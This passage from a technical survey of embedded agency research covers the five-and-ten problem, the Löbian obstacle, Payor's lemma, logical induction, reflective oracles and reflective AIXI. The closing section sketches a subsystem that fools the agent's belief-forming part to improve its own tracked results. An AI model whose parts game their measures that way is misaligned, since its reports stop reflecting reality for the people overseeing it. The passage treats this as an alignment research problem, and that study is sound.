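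Any programmer could write an agent that returns 10, so the five-and-ten problem can seem unimportant. Demski and Garrabrant reply that whoever plugs different agents into the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". The four tests help to show what is missing. The five-and-ten problem has exact objects, an obvious standard of success and a trivial solution. The general problem it illustrates would need a class of worlds without ready-made holes and a standard for how well an agent chooses in them, and nobody had either.

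### The Löbian obstacle

The question of trust comes up when an agent considers building another agent or rewriting itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in 2013 under the name "tiling agents". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain the term in *Understanding Trust* (2025). A set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a plane.

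An agent that could predict everything its successor will do would already be as smart as the successor, so it cannot check a smarter successor's actions one by one. This observation is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and reasoning that respects it is called Vingean reflection. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a report on Vingean reflection that MIRI released in January 2015, the fourth of six on its research agenda. They argued that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the principle. An ideal maximizer has unlimited time to think, so it can work out everything that any successor would do and never has to trust one.

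Proofs offer a way to reason about a successor in general terms. Suppose an agent has a goal $G$ and takes an action $a$ only if it can prove, in theory $T$, that $a \to G$. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but has a faster computer, and so will find proofs that the agent cannot. The natural argument for building it goes like this:

1. The successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to G$.
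2. If $T$ proves $b \to G$, then $b \to G$ is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, it will achieve $G$.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$, and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves this only for actions $b$ for which it also proves $b \to G$. For a harmful action there should be no such proof, so the agent cannot rule out that the successor will "prove" the action safe and take it. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, the agent could approve the successor only by checking each possible action itself, which defeats the purpose of a smarter successor.

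The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus, for every sentence $P$, the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $P$, then $P$". Build $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and $T_3$ from $T_2$. An agent that uses $T_3$ can carry out step 2 for a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The agent that uses $T_0$ can approve only a successor with a still weaker theory. Each generation may have better hardware but must accept fewer axioms than the one before. The same obstacle applies to an agent that never builds anything, because its future self is also a successor.

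The Löbian obstacle arises when a successor's reasoning is beyond the agent's understanding. A sceptic could still expect it to be harmless in practice, since people routinely prove useful facts about programs although no general method for doing so can exist. However, those proofs mostly concern programs whose behaviour the prover understands. A stronger objection is that no realistic agent would act on proofs alone. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that an agent was unlikely to do so, and defended formal proof only as the best model of abstract reasoning then available.

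### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose several programs play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Let $x$ be the statement that they all cooperate, and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove $x$. A proof of $x$ would then make $x$ true, so by Löb's theorem $x$ is provable, and they all cooperate. The mechanism is the same as in the five-and-ten problem, but here the self-fulfilling proof leads to a good outcome.

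James Payor found another route to the same result, which Andrew Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023):

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box(\Box x \to x) \to x, \text{ then } \vdash x.$$

The proof needs neither the self-referential sentence $S$ nor fact (c):

1. $\vdash x \to (\Box x \to x)$, because if $x$ is true then anything implies it.
2. By (a) and (b), $\vdash \Box x \to \Box(\Box x \to x)$.
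3. With the assumption, this gives $\vdash \Box x \to x$.
4. By (a), $\vdash \Box(\Box x \to x)$.
5. The assumption now gives $\vdash x$.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads $x$ as "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member then only has to be convinced that the group would cooperate if everyone believed it would, rather than that the others will cooperate.

In November 2025, Demski compared the two results in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He calls $\Box x$ belief, $\Box x \to x$ reliability and $\Box(\Box x \to x)$ trust. By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief, so a logical agent can trust its belief about $x$ only if it already believes $x$. The converse is trivial, so trust and belief are equivalent. This equivalence cannot be right for agents that reason with probabilities, since a weather forecaster can be sure that a forecast is reliable and still give rain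 a 5% chance. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile, because it can fail when one program uses a slightly stronger theory than another, even if everyone is confident that both theories are sound.

Demski expects Payor's lemma to carry over to probabilities better. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, he conjectured that some version of it holds in many systems where probabilities can refer to themselves, though his theorem was only limited evidence for this. The lemma is also not yet a method for making decisions. Critch's programs start with a definition of cooperation, and Demski was unsure how to handle a problem that comes without one.

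One reader of Demski's comparison objected to the word "reliability". The reader argued that an agent that makes $\Box x \to x$ true is prepared to bring $x$ about because it believes $x$, which is "harmful fatalism" if $x$ is bad. That description fits the agent that takes the $5. The agent would do better if it made $P$ false whenever $P$ was provable, because a consistent theory could then not prove $P$.

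### Logical induction

Both failures so far depend on agents that rely on proof alone and have no degrees of confidence in unproved claims. Ordinary probability theory can't supply these, because it doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory theory of such uncertainty. Researchers had instead collected properties that a good reasoner should have. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski showed that some of these properties, though each is sensible on its own, can't all hold in any method that a computer can approximate.

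Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with one criterion. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices: on day $n$, anyone can buy or sell shares in a sentence at the reasoner's current probability for it, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. A trader exploits the prices if the set

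$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} B_i\Big) \;:\; n = 1, 2, 3, \dots;\;\; W \in \mathcal{C}(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here

- $B_i$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$, including the cash that changes hands;
- $D_n$ is the set of theorems proved by day $n$;
- $\mathcal{C}(D_n)$ contains every way of assigning "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true;
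- $W(\dots)$ is the value of the trader's holdings if $W$ is the correct assignment.

A trader that exploits the prices has limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some power of $n$.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks losing money only until the deductive process proves the sentence. From then on, every new share brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits these prices.

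Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day, and then looks for prices at which the big trader would not want to trade. Self-reference threatens to make this impossible. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At any lower price traders should buy it, and at 50 cents or more they should sell. The solution is to require that a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, as if it could read them only to finite precision. Between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there must then be a price at which it does neither. (Reflective oracles, which date from 2015, get round similar paradoxes by randomizing.)

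The algorithm was built to be computable and hard to exploit, but ten other properties on the old list turned out to follow. One is that a logical inductor learns patterns faster than deduction can confirm them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. After enough examples, the inductor will be nearly certain that the next output is one of the three, long before the program could finish running.

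Two of the other properties concern trust. The first is that a logical inductor based on a consistent theory becomes almost certain, for large enough $n$, by day $n$, that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ symbols or fewer. This holds for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows. The inductor learns the same about any other consistent theory, even one strong enough to prove the inductor's own theory consistent. It never becomes certain that its theory is free of contradictions with proofs of any length, so the result is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The second property is self-trust, which means that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Human mathematicians also trust their later, better-informed selves most of the time, but a theory cannot establish the reliability of its own proofs in this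 way.

On the first three of the four tests, logical induction does as well as Solomonoff's problem. Its objects are exact, the criterion defines success, and a solution exists and is even computable. It is also good evidence that a vague confusion in this area can become a formal problem, and that the first list of requirements may be the wrong place to look for one. Its coverage is narrower, because it deals with a reasoner that is too small to know all the consequences of its beliefs and can have beliefs about itself, but not with physical parts or missing channels. Its guarantees are also mostly about the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

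Above all, a logical inductor doesn't act. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it does not even choose what to think about, and they describe its answers to questions about impossible situations as "interesting but unclear". Suppose an agent uses one to choose between the $5 and the $10, and the price of "the agent takes the $10" has fallen to a tenth of a cent. The expected payoff from taking the $10 depends on the ratio of two tiny prices, and an error of a tenth of a cent in one of them can make a certain $10 look like a certain $0. The agent then takes the $5, so it never sees what the $10 would have brought. The logical induction criterion permits such errors as long as they shrink quickly enough that no trader can make unlimited money from them.

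### Trust without proofs

Self-trust in logical induction covers only beliefs, but a successor also has to act. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noted that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results on trust in successors for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

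The first result is easy to prove. If the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, and its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any policy that includes a modification has an equivalent policy without one. But this agent has already planned everything its later self will do, so it does not need to trust that self, and the result does not address the Vingean principle.

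The second result is for an agent that chooses one response at a time while unsure of the others. Such an agent can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it does better to press red, and may end up with only $5. If it could rewrite itself to press green both times, it would want to. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent faces no such traps. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" because it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

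### Is it the same difficulty?

Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that harms the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but it rules out a proof that the agent needs in the successor problem. In both problems, the agent's actions depend on what a theory proves, and that theory can also describe the agent.

Agents that reason with probabilities still face both problems, so the theorem is not the whole cause. In the five-and-ten problem, they run into a division by zero or absurd expectations about unlikely actions instead of a contradiction. In the problem of trust, they run into the red and green buttons instead of a missing proof. The remaining difficulties are not much alike. The first agent needs to know what would happen if it did something it is sure not to do, and the second needs grounds for confidence in choices it cannot foresee. Demski and Garrabrant later put the first difficulty under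 decision theory and the second under robust delegation.

The standards of success also differ. An outside observer can judge success in the five-and-ten problem by how much money the agent gets. Tiling has no such external measure, since it requires only that an agent not want to change the properties in question. An agent that always took the $5, and built only successors that did the same, could tile perfectly. A one-line program that returns 10 gets the money but doesn't evaluate successors.

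The two problems are still connected, because an agent can apply the standard for trust to its own way of choosing. Demski and colleagues point out that causal decision theory fails to tile in Newcomb's problem. If a causal agent learns about the two boxes before the predictor has examined it, it would expect to get far more money by becoming an agent that takes one box, so it would rewrite itself. Tiling therefore counts against causal decision theory, but an agent that passes this test could still take the $5.

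## 2015 to 2016: reflective oracles and agents that can model their equals

An agent cannot always predict another program by running it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other, each ends up running a copy of itself that is running the other, and neither ever finishes. No other method of prediction could work for both players either. If the second player predicts that the first will choose heads, the second will choose tails, but the first would predict that and choose tails too.

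Classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomize, so that each chooses heads half the time. But it treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list, while in the physical world players are ordinary objects, like rocks or clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent reasons about other agents the same way it reasons about the rest of its environment. They gave every program in the modeled world, including the agents, access to a device that answers questions about what programs do.

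### What a reflective oracle answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers some class of questions in a single step. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any program that doesn't use an oracle will ever stop. It would not help the two players, because each one's opponent also uses an oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

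A query consists of a machine $T$ (which can flip coins), an input $x$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it may pick its answer at random, independently each time. Write $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that it answers 1. The oracle is reflective if two rules hold for every query:

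$$P(T^O(x) = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1,$$
$$P(T^O(x) = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0.$$

$T^O$ means $T$ run with access to $O$. The rules never conflict, because the two output probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. When neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or randomize.

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any $p$ below 0.6 and 0 for any $p$ above 0.7. In between, it may give either answer or randomize, because nothing determines what the machine would have output in the runs that never end. A stricter version of the definition requires a single cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7, with the answer 1 below it and 0 above it, so the oracle can randomize only at the cutoff. For a machine that always halts, the two versions agree, and the oracle has a choice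 only when $p$ is exactly the probability that the machine outputs 1.

That freedom is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let $T$ be a machine that queries the oracle on whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the result. If the oracle returns 1 with probability $a$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - a$.

- If $a$ is less than 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first rule requires $a = 1$. This is a contradiction.
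- If $a$ is greater than 1/2, then $T$ outputs 0 more than half the time, so the second rule requires $a = 0$. This is also a contradiction.
- If $a$ is exactly 1/2, then $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer as it does.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query each way half the time.

### Why such an oracle exists

The liar machine is a small example of how the existence proof works. A guess for $a$ determines how often $T$ would output 1, which determines the values of $a$ that the rules permit. A guess below 1/2 permits only 1, a guess above 1/2 permits only 0, and a guess of exactly 1/2 permits anything from 0 to 1. The graph of permitted values against guesses is therefore a horizontal line at height 1 that drops vertically at 1/2 and continues at height 0. It has to cross the diagonal, where the guess is one of the values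 it permits. Without randomization, the graph would have no vertical segment and would jump over the diagonal.

The general proof starts with a guess about the oracle's answers to all queries and the output probability of every machine. The rules for revising the guess follow each machine's next step of computation. For instance, if a machine is about to flip a coin or call the oracle, its revised output probability must be the average of the output probabilities of the states it could move to, weighted by the chance of each move. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees that at least one guess is among its own permitted revisions, but not that there is only one. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of each guess to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted. Letting the oracle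 randomize satisfies this condition.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can make a decision with one call to the oracle. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and let $\bar u(0)$ and $\bar u(1)$ be the expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a world in which the agent's output is set to 0 or to 1. Define a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$P(E = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,1 + \bar u(1) - \bar u(0)\,\big].$$

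The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half and uses the answer as its action. If one action is better, the oracle must return that action. If the two are equally good, the oracle may randomize without making the agent worse off.

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 0 be taking the $5, action 1 be taking the $10, and utility be a tenth of the payoff in dollars. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 0.5) = 0.75$, so the agent takes the $10. No spurious proof can mislead it, because it considers a world with a different action substituted in, rather than a logical "if" with a false condition. Fallenstein and colleagues have built a causal decision theorist that can handle self-reference, but they take the version of the world with a slot for the action as given,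 and leave open where the agent's counterfactuals come from.

The same agents can play matching pennies. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads, and let heads be action 1. The first player wins with heads if the second plays heads, so the formula gives $P(E_1 = 1) = h_2$. For the second player it gives $P(E_2 = 1) = 1 - h_1$. If $h_2$ were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make the first player always choose heads and therefore the second always choose tails, which contradicts $h_2$ being above 1/2. Similar reasoning rules out $h_2$ below 1/2 and any value of $h_1$ other than 1/2. Both players must therefore choose heads exactly half the time, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

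This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if the oracle is reflective. They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. For suitable finite sets of queries, they can also turn the queries into a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. Three players are enough for the liar machine's single query.

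Two consequences matter for embedded agency. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, if two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, both drive on the left under one reflective oracle and on the right under another. Under a third, each driver chooses a side at random, and they often crash.

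### Reflective AIXI

The second use of the oracle was to repair universal prediction. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) call these two theories the closest thing to a definition of learning optimally in the real world, but they object that the theories' environments cannot contain other systems of equal power.

A stronger ordinary oracle does not remove this flaw. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the gap between the predictor and the machines it considers reappears relative to any oracle that never randomizes. A predictor with a more powerful oracle can cover all the old hypotheses, but the best predictor for machines with the new oracle is again not one of those machines. A reflective oracle closes the gap in four steps.

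1. *Take all machines with access to the oracle as hypotheses.* Each one reads the history so far and outputs the next bit of the percept. (Earlier versions used oracles that answered questions about whole strings of output, since an environment never stops producing bits, but *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, as the title of a post on the Alignment Forum puts it.)
2. *Fill the gaps.* Some machines run forever on some inputs, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 as $p$ rises, and the agent can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The agent uses this point as the machine's probability of outputting 1. In the example above it might be 0.65, which would divide the missing 0.1 equally between the two outputs. Every machine now defines a proper environment.
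3. *Mix the environments.* Give each environment $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ that favours short programs. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the mixture predicts the next percept $e$ by

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a), \qquad w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\bar\xi(h)}.$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in $h$, given the actions, and $\bar\xi$ is the mixture with its gaps filled by the oracle. A machine with the oracle can approximate this sum from below, so it can produce percepts with these probabilities. That machine is on the list from step 1, so $\bar\xi$ is one of the hypotheses. The definition is not circular, because predicting the next percept requires $\bar\xi$ only for the shorter history $h$.

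4. *Choose actions.* The agent calculates the value of each action by looking ahead, as AIXI does, with later rewards discounted so that the distant future matters less and less. An ordinary program could compare two equal values to ever more decimal places without discovering that they are equal. The oracle settles the comparison in one call, as in the decision rule above, and if the values are equal either answer will do.

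The whole agent is now a machine with access to the oracle, so an environment that contains it is also such a machine. The agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds with other reflective AIXIs and with agents that model it in turn.

### A class that contains its own best players

Reflective AIXI gave Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein the means to attack Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem. In full, the problem is to find a class of strategies and a class of games such that, whichever game and opponents from these classes a player faces,

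- the player's beliefs give some probability to everything that can really happen, and
- some strategy that is optimal given those beliefs belongs to the class of strategies.

It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a player's best response whenever the player believes the opponent's strategy is also in the class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

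*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses the class of everything that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as the optimal strategy for an agent with any prior that a computer can approximate from below. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the fuller treatment and the proofs about games.

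The original existence proof gave no way to find a reflective oracle. The 2016 paper gave one by showing that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can approach the oracle's answers by revising its guesses. The halting problem is limit-computable in the same way, because a program can guess that another program never halts and change the guess if it sees that program halt.

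The algorithm for the oracle lists all queries in order. At stage $k$ it assigns answer probabilities to the first $k$ queries, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps to check that the answers have not broken a rule so far. It then refines these answers slightly and adds another query. If every way of doing this breaks a rule, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, and at least one path continues forever because a reflective oracle exists. The algorithm therefore backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and each answer converges.

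A reflective oracle is weaker than it appears, because it can return any answer about a machine that never halts. Its answers therefore do not in general reveal which machines halt.

If all the agents know the game and each other's strategies, mutually optimal strategies exist, and a machine with the oracle can compute them. If they know neither, Bayesian agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose two of them are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior, like those mentioned earlier, in favour of its current policy, so neither ever experiments.

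Thompson sampling, a method that explores more, avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over a long stretch, and then draws again. If every agent does this, the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1 for any small $\varepsilon$. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents do not know at the start that other agents exist. They do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their plans for those situations may stay bad. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

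### What the 2025 proof added

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, about Bayesian players in a known repeated game, followed immediately. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, which Leike and Taylor wrote with Wyeth and Hutter, the earlier work did not formulate or prove this part quite correctly. The new proof constructs a strategy $\zeta$ in the class that gives every other strategy in the class at least some fixed fraction of its probability. A player that models each opponent as $\zeta$ therefore has a grain of truth, whichever strategies in the class the opponents use. If all players do this and respond optimally, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the earlier paper had said was necessary. The proof also extends reflective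 oracles from bits to any finite set of symbols, including separate sets for actions and percepts.

In matching pennies, the players eventually choose nearly at random if they care mostly about the present round. This is surprising because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomize unless its two options are exactly equal in value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 to argue that such players cannot learn to predict each other. If a small random number is added to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players won't randomize, and anyone who can predict them can exploit them. This argument doesn't apply to the new results because a payoff altered by an arbitrary real number generally falls outside the countable class of games. Within the class, the oracle supplies outputs for machines that run forever, which influences the players' beliefs enough to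 make the two values exactly equal.

John Nachbar had proved another impossibility result, which covers matching pennies. It assumes that for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the first would take with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that uses the oracle in round $t$ to do the opposite of what the $t$-th machine on the list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

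### What a predictor gains from being in its own class

Kusum showed in 2026 that belonging to one's own class also helps with a problem that involves no other agents. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn the repetition. The rule covers only half of the sequence, so no computable hypothesis describes the whole.

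The reflective predictor does learn it. Consider a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. It is a legitimate member of the class, because the predictor is. The predictor can then fall behind it only by a bounded amount, and this is possible only if the predictor comes to obey the rule too. The same argument works for rules that merely keep the probability of a 1 within some range. If $d_t$ is the distance between the forecast and the permitted range at step $t$, and the rule takes $K$ bits to describe, then

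$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot (K + C)$$

for some constant $C$. This is Solomonoff's bound with the complexity of the rule in place of the complexity of the whole world.

An embedded agent faces a sequence of this kind when it treats its own actions as part of the data. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that does so with Solomonoff's ordinary mixture. They proved that, in an environment that repeats each action back as a percept, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from learning that the environment does this. An adversary would have to pick those sequences, and the agent might never produce one itself, but a reflective agent does not have the problem. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses a reflective predictor for actions and percepts together.

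### The four tests

Reflective oracles solve Kalai and Lehrer's formal problem, which passes the first three tests with one reservation. Its strategies, games and beliefs are exact mathematical objects, the two conditions define success, and a solution exists. The reservation is that the conditions don't specify how large each player's class of strategies should be. A single Nash equilibrium satisfies them if each player's class contains only the strategy it plays there. The reflective class is a real solution because it includes every computable strategy. Researchers understood this requirement, but the two conditions leave it out.

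The reflective oracle framework does less well on coverage. Of the four features of embeddedness, it was designed to handle one part of the agent's being smaller than its world, namely that the world may contain things as powerful as the agent. Its later successes with partial rules and with predicting one's own actions are weak evidence for the common cause described at the start, which would let a tool built for one feature handle another. They are weak because the gain in each case comes from the same source, a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. The framework leaves the remaining features mostly untouched.

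The clearest case is the missing boundary between agent and environment. The one-shot agents are programs inside a world program, but the modeller marks where the action goes in. Reflective AIXI keeps AIXI's separate streams of actions and percepts. It can consider a world in which its actions stop having any effect, but not one in which a falling anvil changes the calculation that produces them, so Bensinger's objection still stands. The environment also can't rewrite the agent, whereas in Orseau and Ring's model it can.

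Reflective AIXI omits limits on computation by design. It is no more powerful than the machines it considers, but it can reason about all of them for an unlimited time between one percept and the next. Fallenstein and colleagues defend this as a way to separate the difficulty of reasoning from inside an environment from the difficulty of limited computing power. If perfect reasoners inside their environment still have some problem, limited computing power cannot be its only cause. This strategy is sensible, but it could mislead if the two difficulties turn out to be one.

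The choice of oracle is a less familiar gap. All the results assume that every agent uses the same oracle, and the paper with the 2025 proof calls this assumption critical and hard to justify. If one driver consults an oracle that favours the left and the other consults one that favours the right, each may be sure of the other's choice and both may be wrong. The range of oracles is also enormous, because an oracle may assert any probabilities about a machine that never halts. For every probability distribution, however uncomputable, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Requiring the oracle to be limit-computable narrows the range but doesn't determine which one to use. Agents with a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might plausibly share an oracle, and an agent that predicts only itself has no need to coordinate with anyone. For strangers, however, the theory assumes the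 agreement that a theory of learning would be expected to explain. It is also unknown whether the grain of truth problem has a general solution that doesn't use reflective oracles.

Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. Their main reason is that, with a limit-computable oracle, it has an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and still give a provisional answer. Exact AIXI in general has no such algorithm, but the version that accepts near-optimal expected reward does, which narrows the advantage. The stronger argument for reflective AIXI is that its hypotheses can include its own world even when that world contains its equals.

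They concede that the model still assumes unlimited computing power, a "serious" limitation. As a result, nobody knows how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Like the ideal maximizers that Fallenstein and Soares criticized, it would never have to trust a successor.

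## 2018 to 2019: four subproblems presented as one

By 2018, MIRI's researchers had results on self-reference, logical uncertainty and agents that model their equals, but each result came with its own assumptions. The posts that introduced Alexei and Emmy that autumn brought these topics together. In them, Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four parts, roughly one for each feature:

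- *Decision theory* is about choosing the best action when the world is not a function of the agent's actions. The five-and-ten problem belongs here.
- *Embedded world-models* is about forming useful beliefs about a world that contains the agent and is much bigger than it.
- *Robust delegation* is about building or becoming a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
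- *Subsystem alignment* is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

"Embedded Agency" says that its four topics "are not four separate problems" but subproblems of one concept. The paper is, by its own description, an informal survey, and it doesn't define that concept mathematically. Nobody can prove or refute the claim of unity in this form, so readers can only judge it by the arguments for it.

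The problems are older than the concept. Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a "refactoring" of a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, and say both lists began with whatever seemed most confusing about optimization in the real world. Problems collected that way could easily have nothing else in common. They might still fit a single formal statement, since physicists studied electricity and magnetism separately long before one set of equations covered both.

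### World-models for a small agent

An agent too small to store a complete model of its world gives the true hypothesis no prior probability, so its beliefs may swing forever between false hypotheses, as in the fair coin example. Demski and Garrabrant add that it can estimate simple averages arbitrarily badly and may misidentify what causes what.

A short description can specify a huge universe, so an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions, yet be able to work out only a few of their consequences. Ordinary Bayesian learning still fails in this case, because to update on an observation, an agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis made it. An agent that can't calculate this probability doesn't know how much weight to give the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true.

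The same trouble occurs in pure mathematics. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that starts with a computable prior over mathematical claims and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing wildly. Logical induction avoids this by giving up Bayesian updating.

A small agent also needs more than one model. An engineer may treat a bridge as a few rigid beams when calculating loads, and as a mass of steel crystals when looking for fatigue. The detailed model takes too much computation to use all the time, so the engineer has to know when to switch to it and how to translate between the two. The models also contradict each other, since rigid beams don't crack. Such a contradiction may be a harmless approximation or a sign that one of the models needs revision, and standard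 probability theory provides little guidance for telling which.

The problem becomes serious when an agent's goals refer to something in one of its models. An agent has an ontological crisis when the things it values turn out to be missing from its better model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant take the term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc. Soares's diamond-making agent would have such a crisis when it learned quantum mechanics. People seem to cope well with changes of this kind. The discovery of quarks didn't make anyone care less about their friends, because friends exist only in high-level models, which the discovery didn't change. Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what should happen when the high-level model does change, as it does for someone who has lived to serve a god and then stops believing in it.

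### Optimizers inside the agent

Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, but a real agent has to build its thinking out of parts that don't think. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with two subsystems, one that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, the easiest way for it to improve its results may be to fool the first. They concede that real agents don't divide so neatly, but the sketch illustrates a requirement they call robustness to relative scale, meaning that a design should not depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

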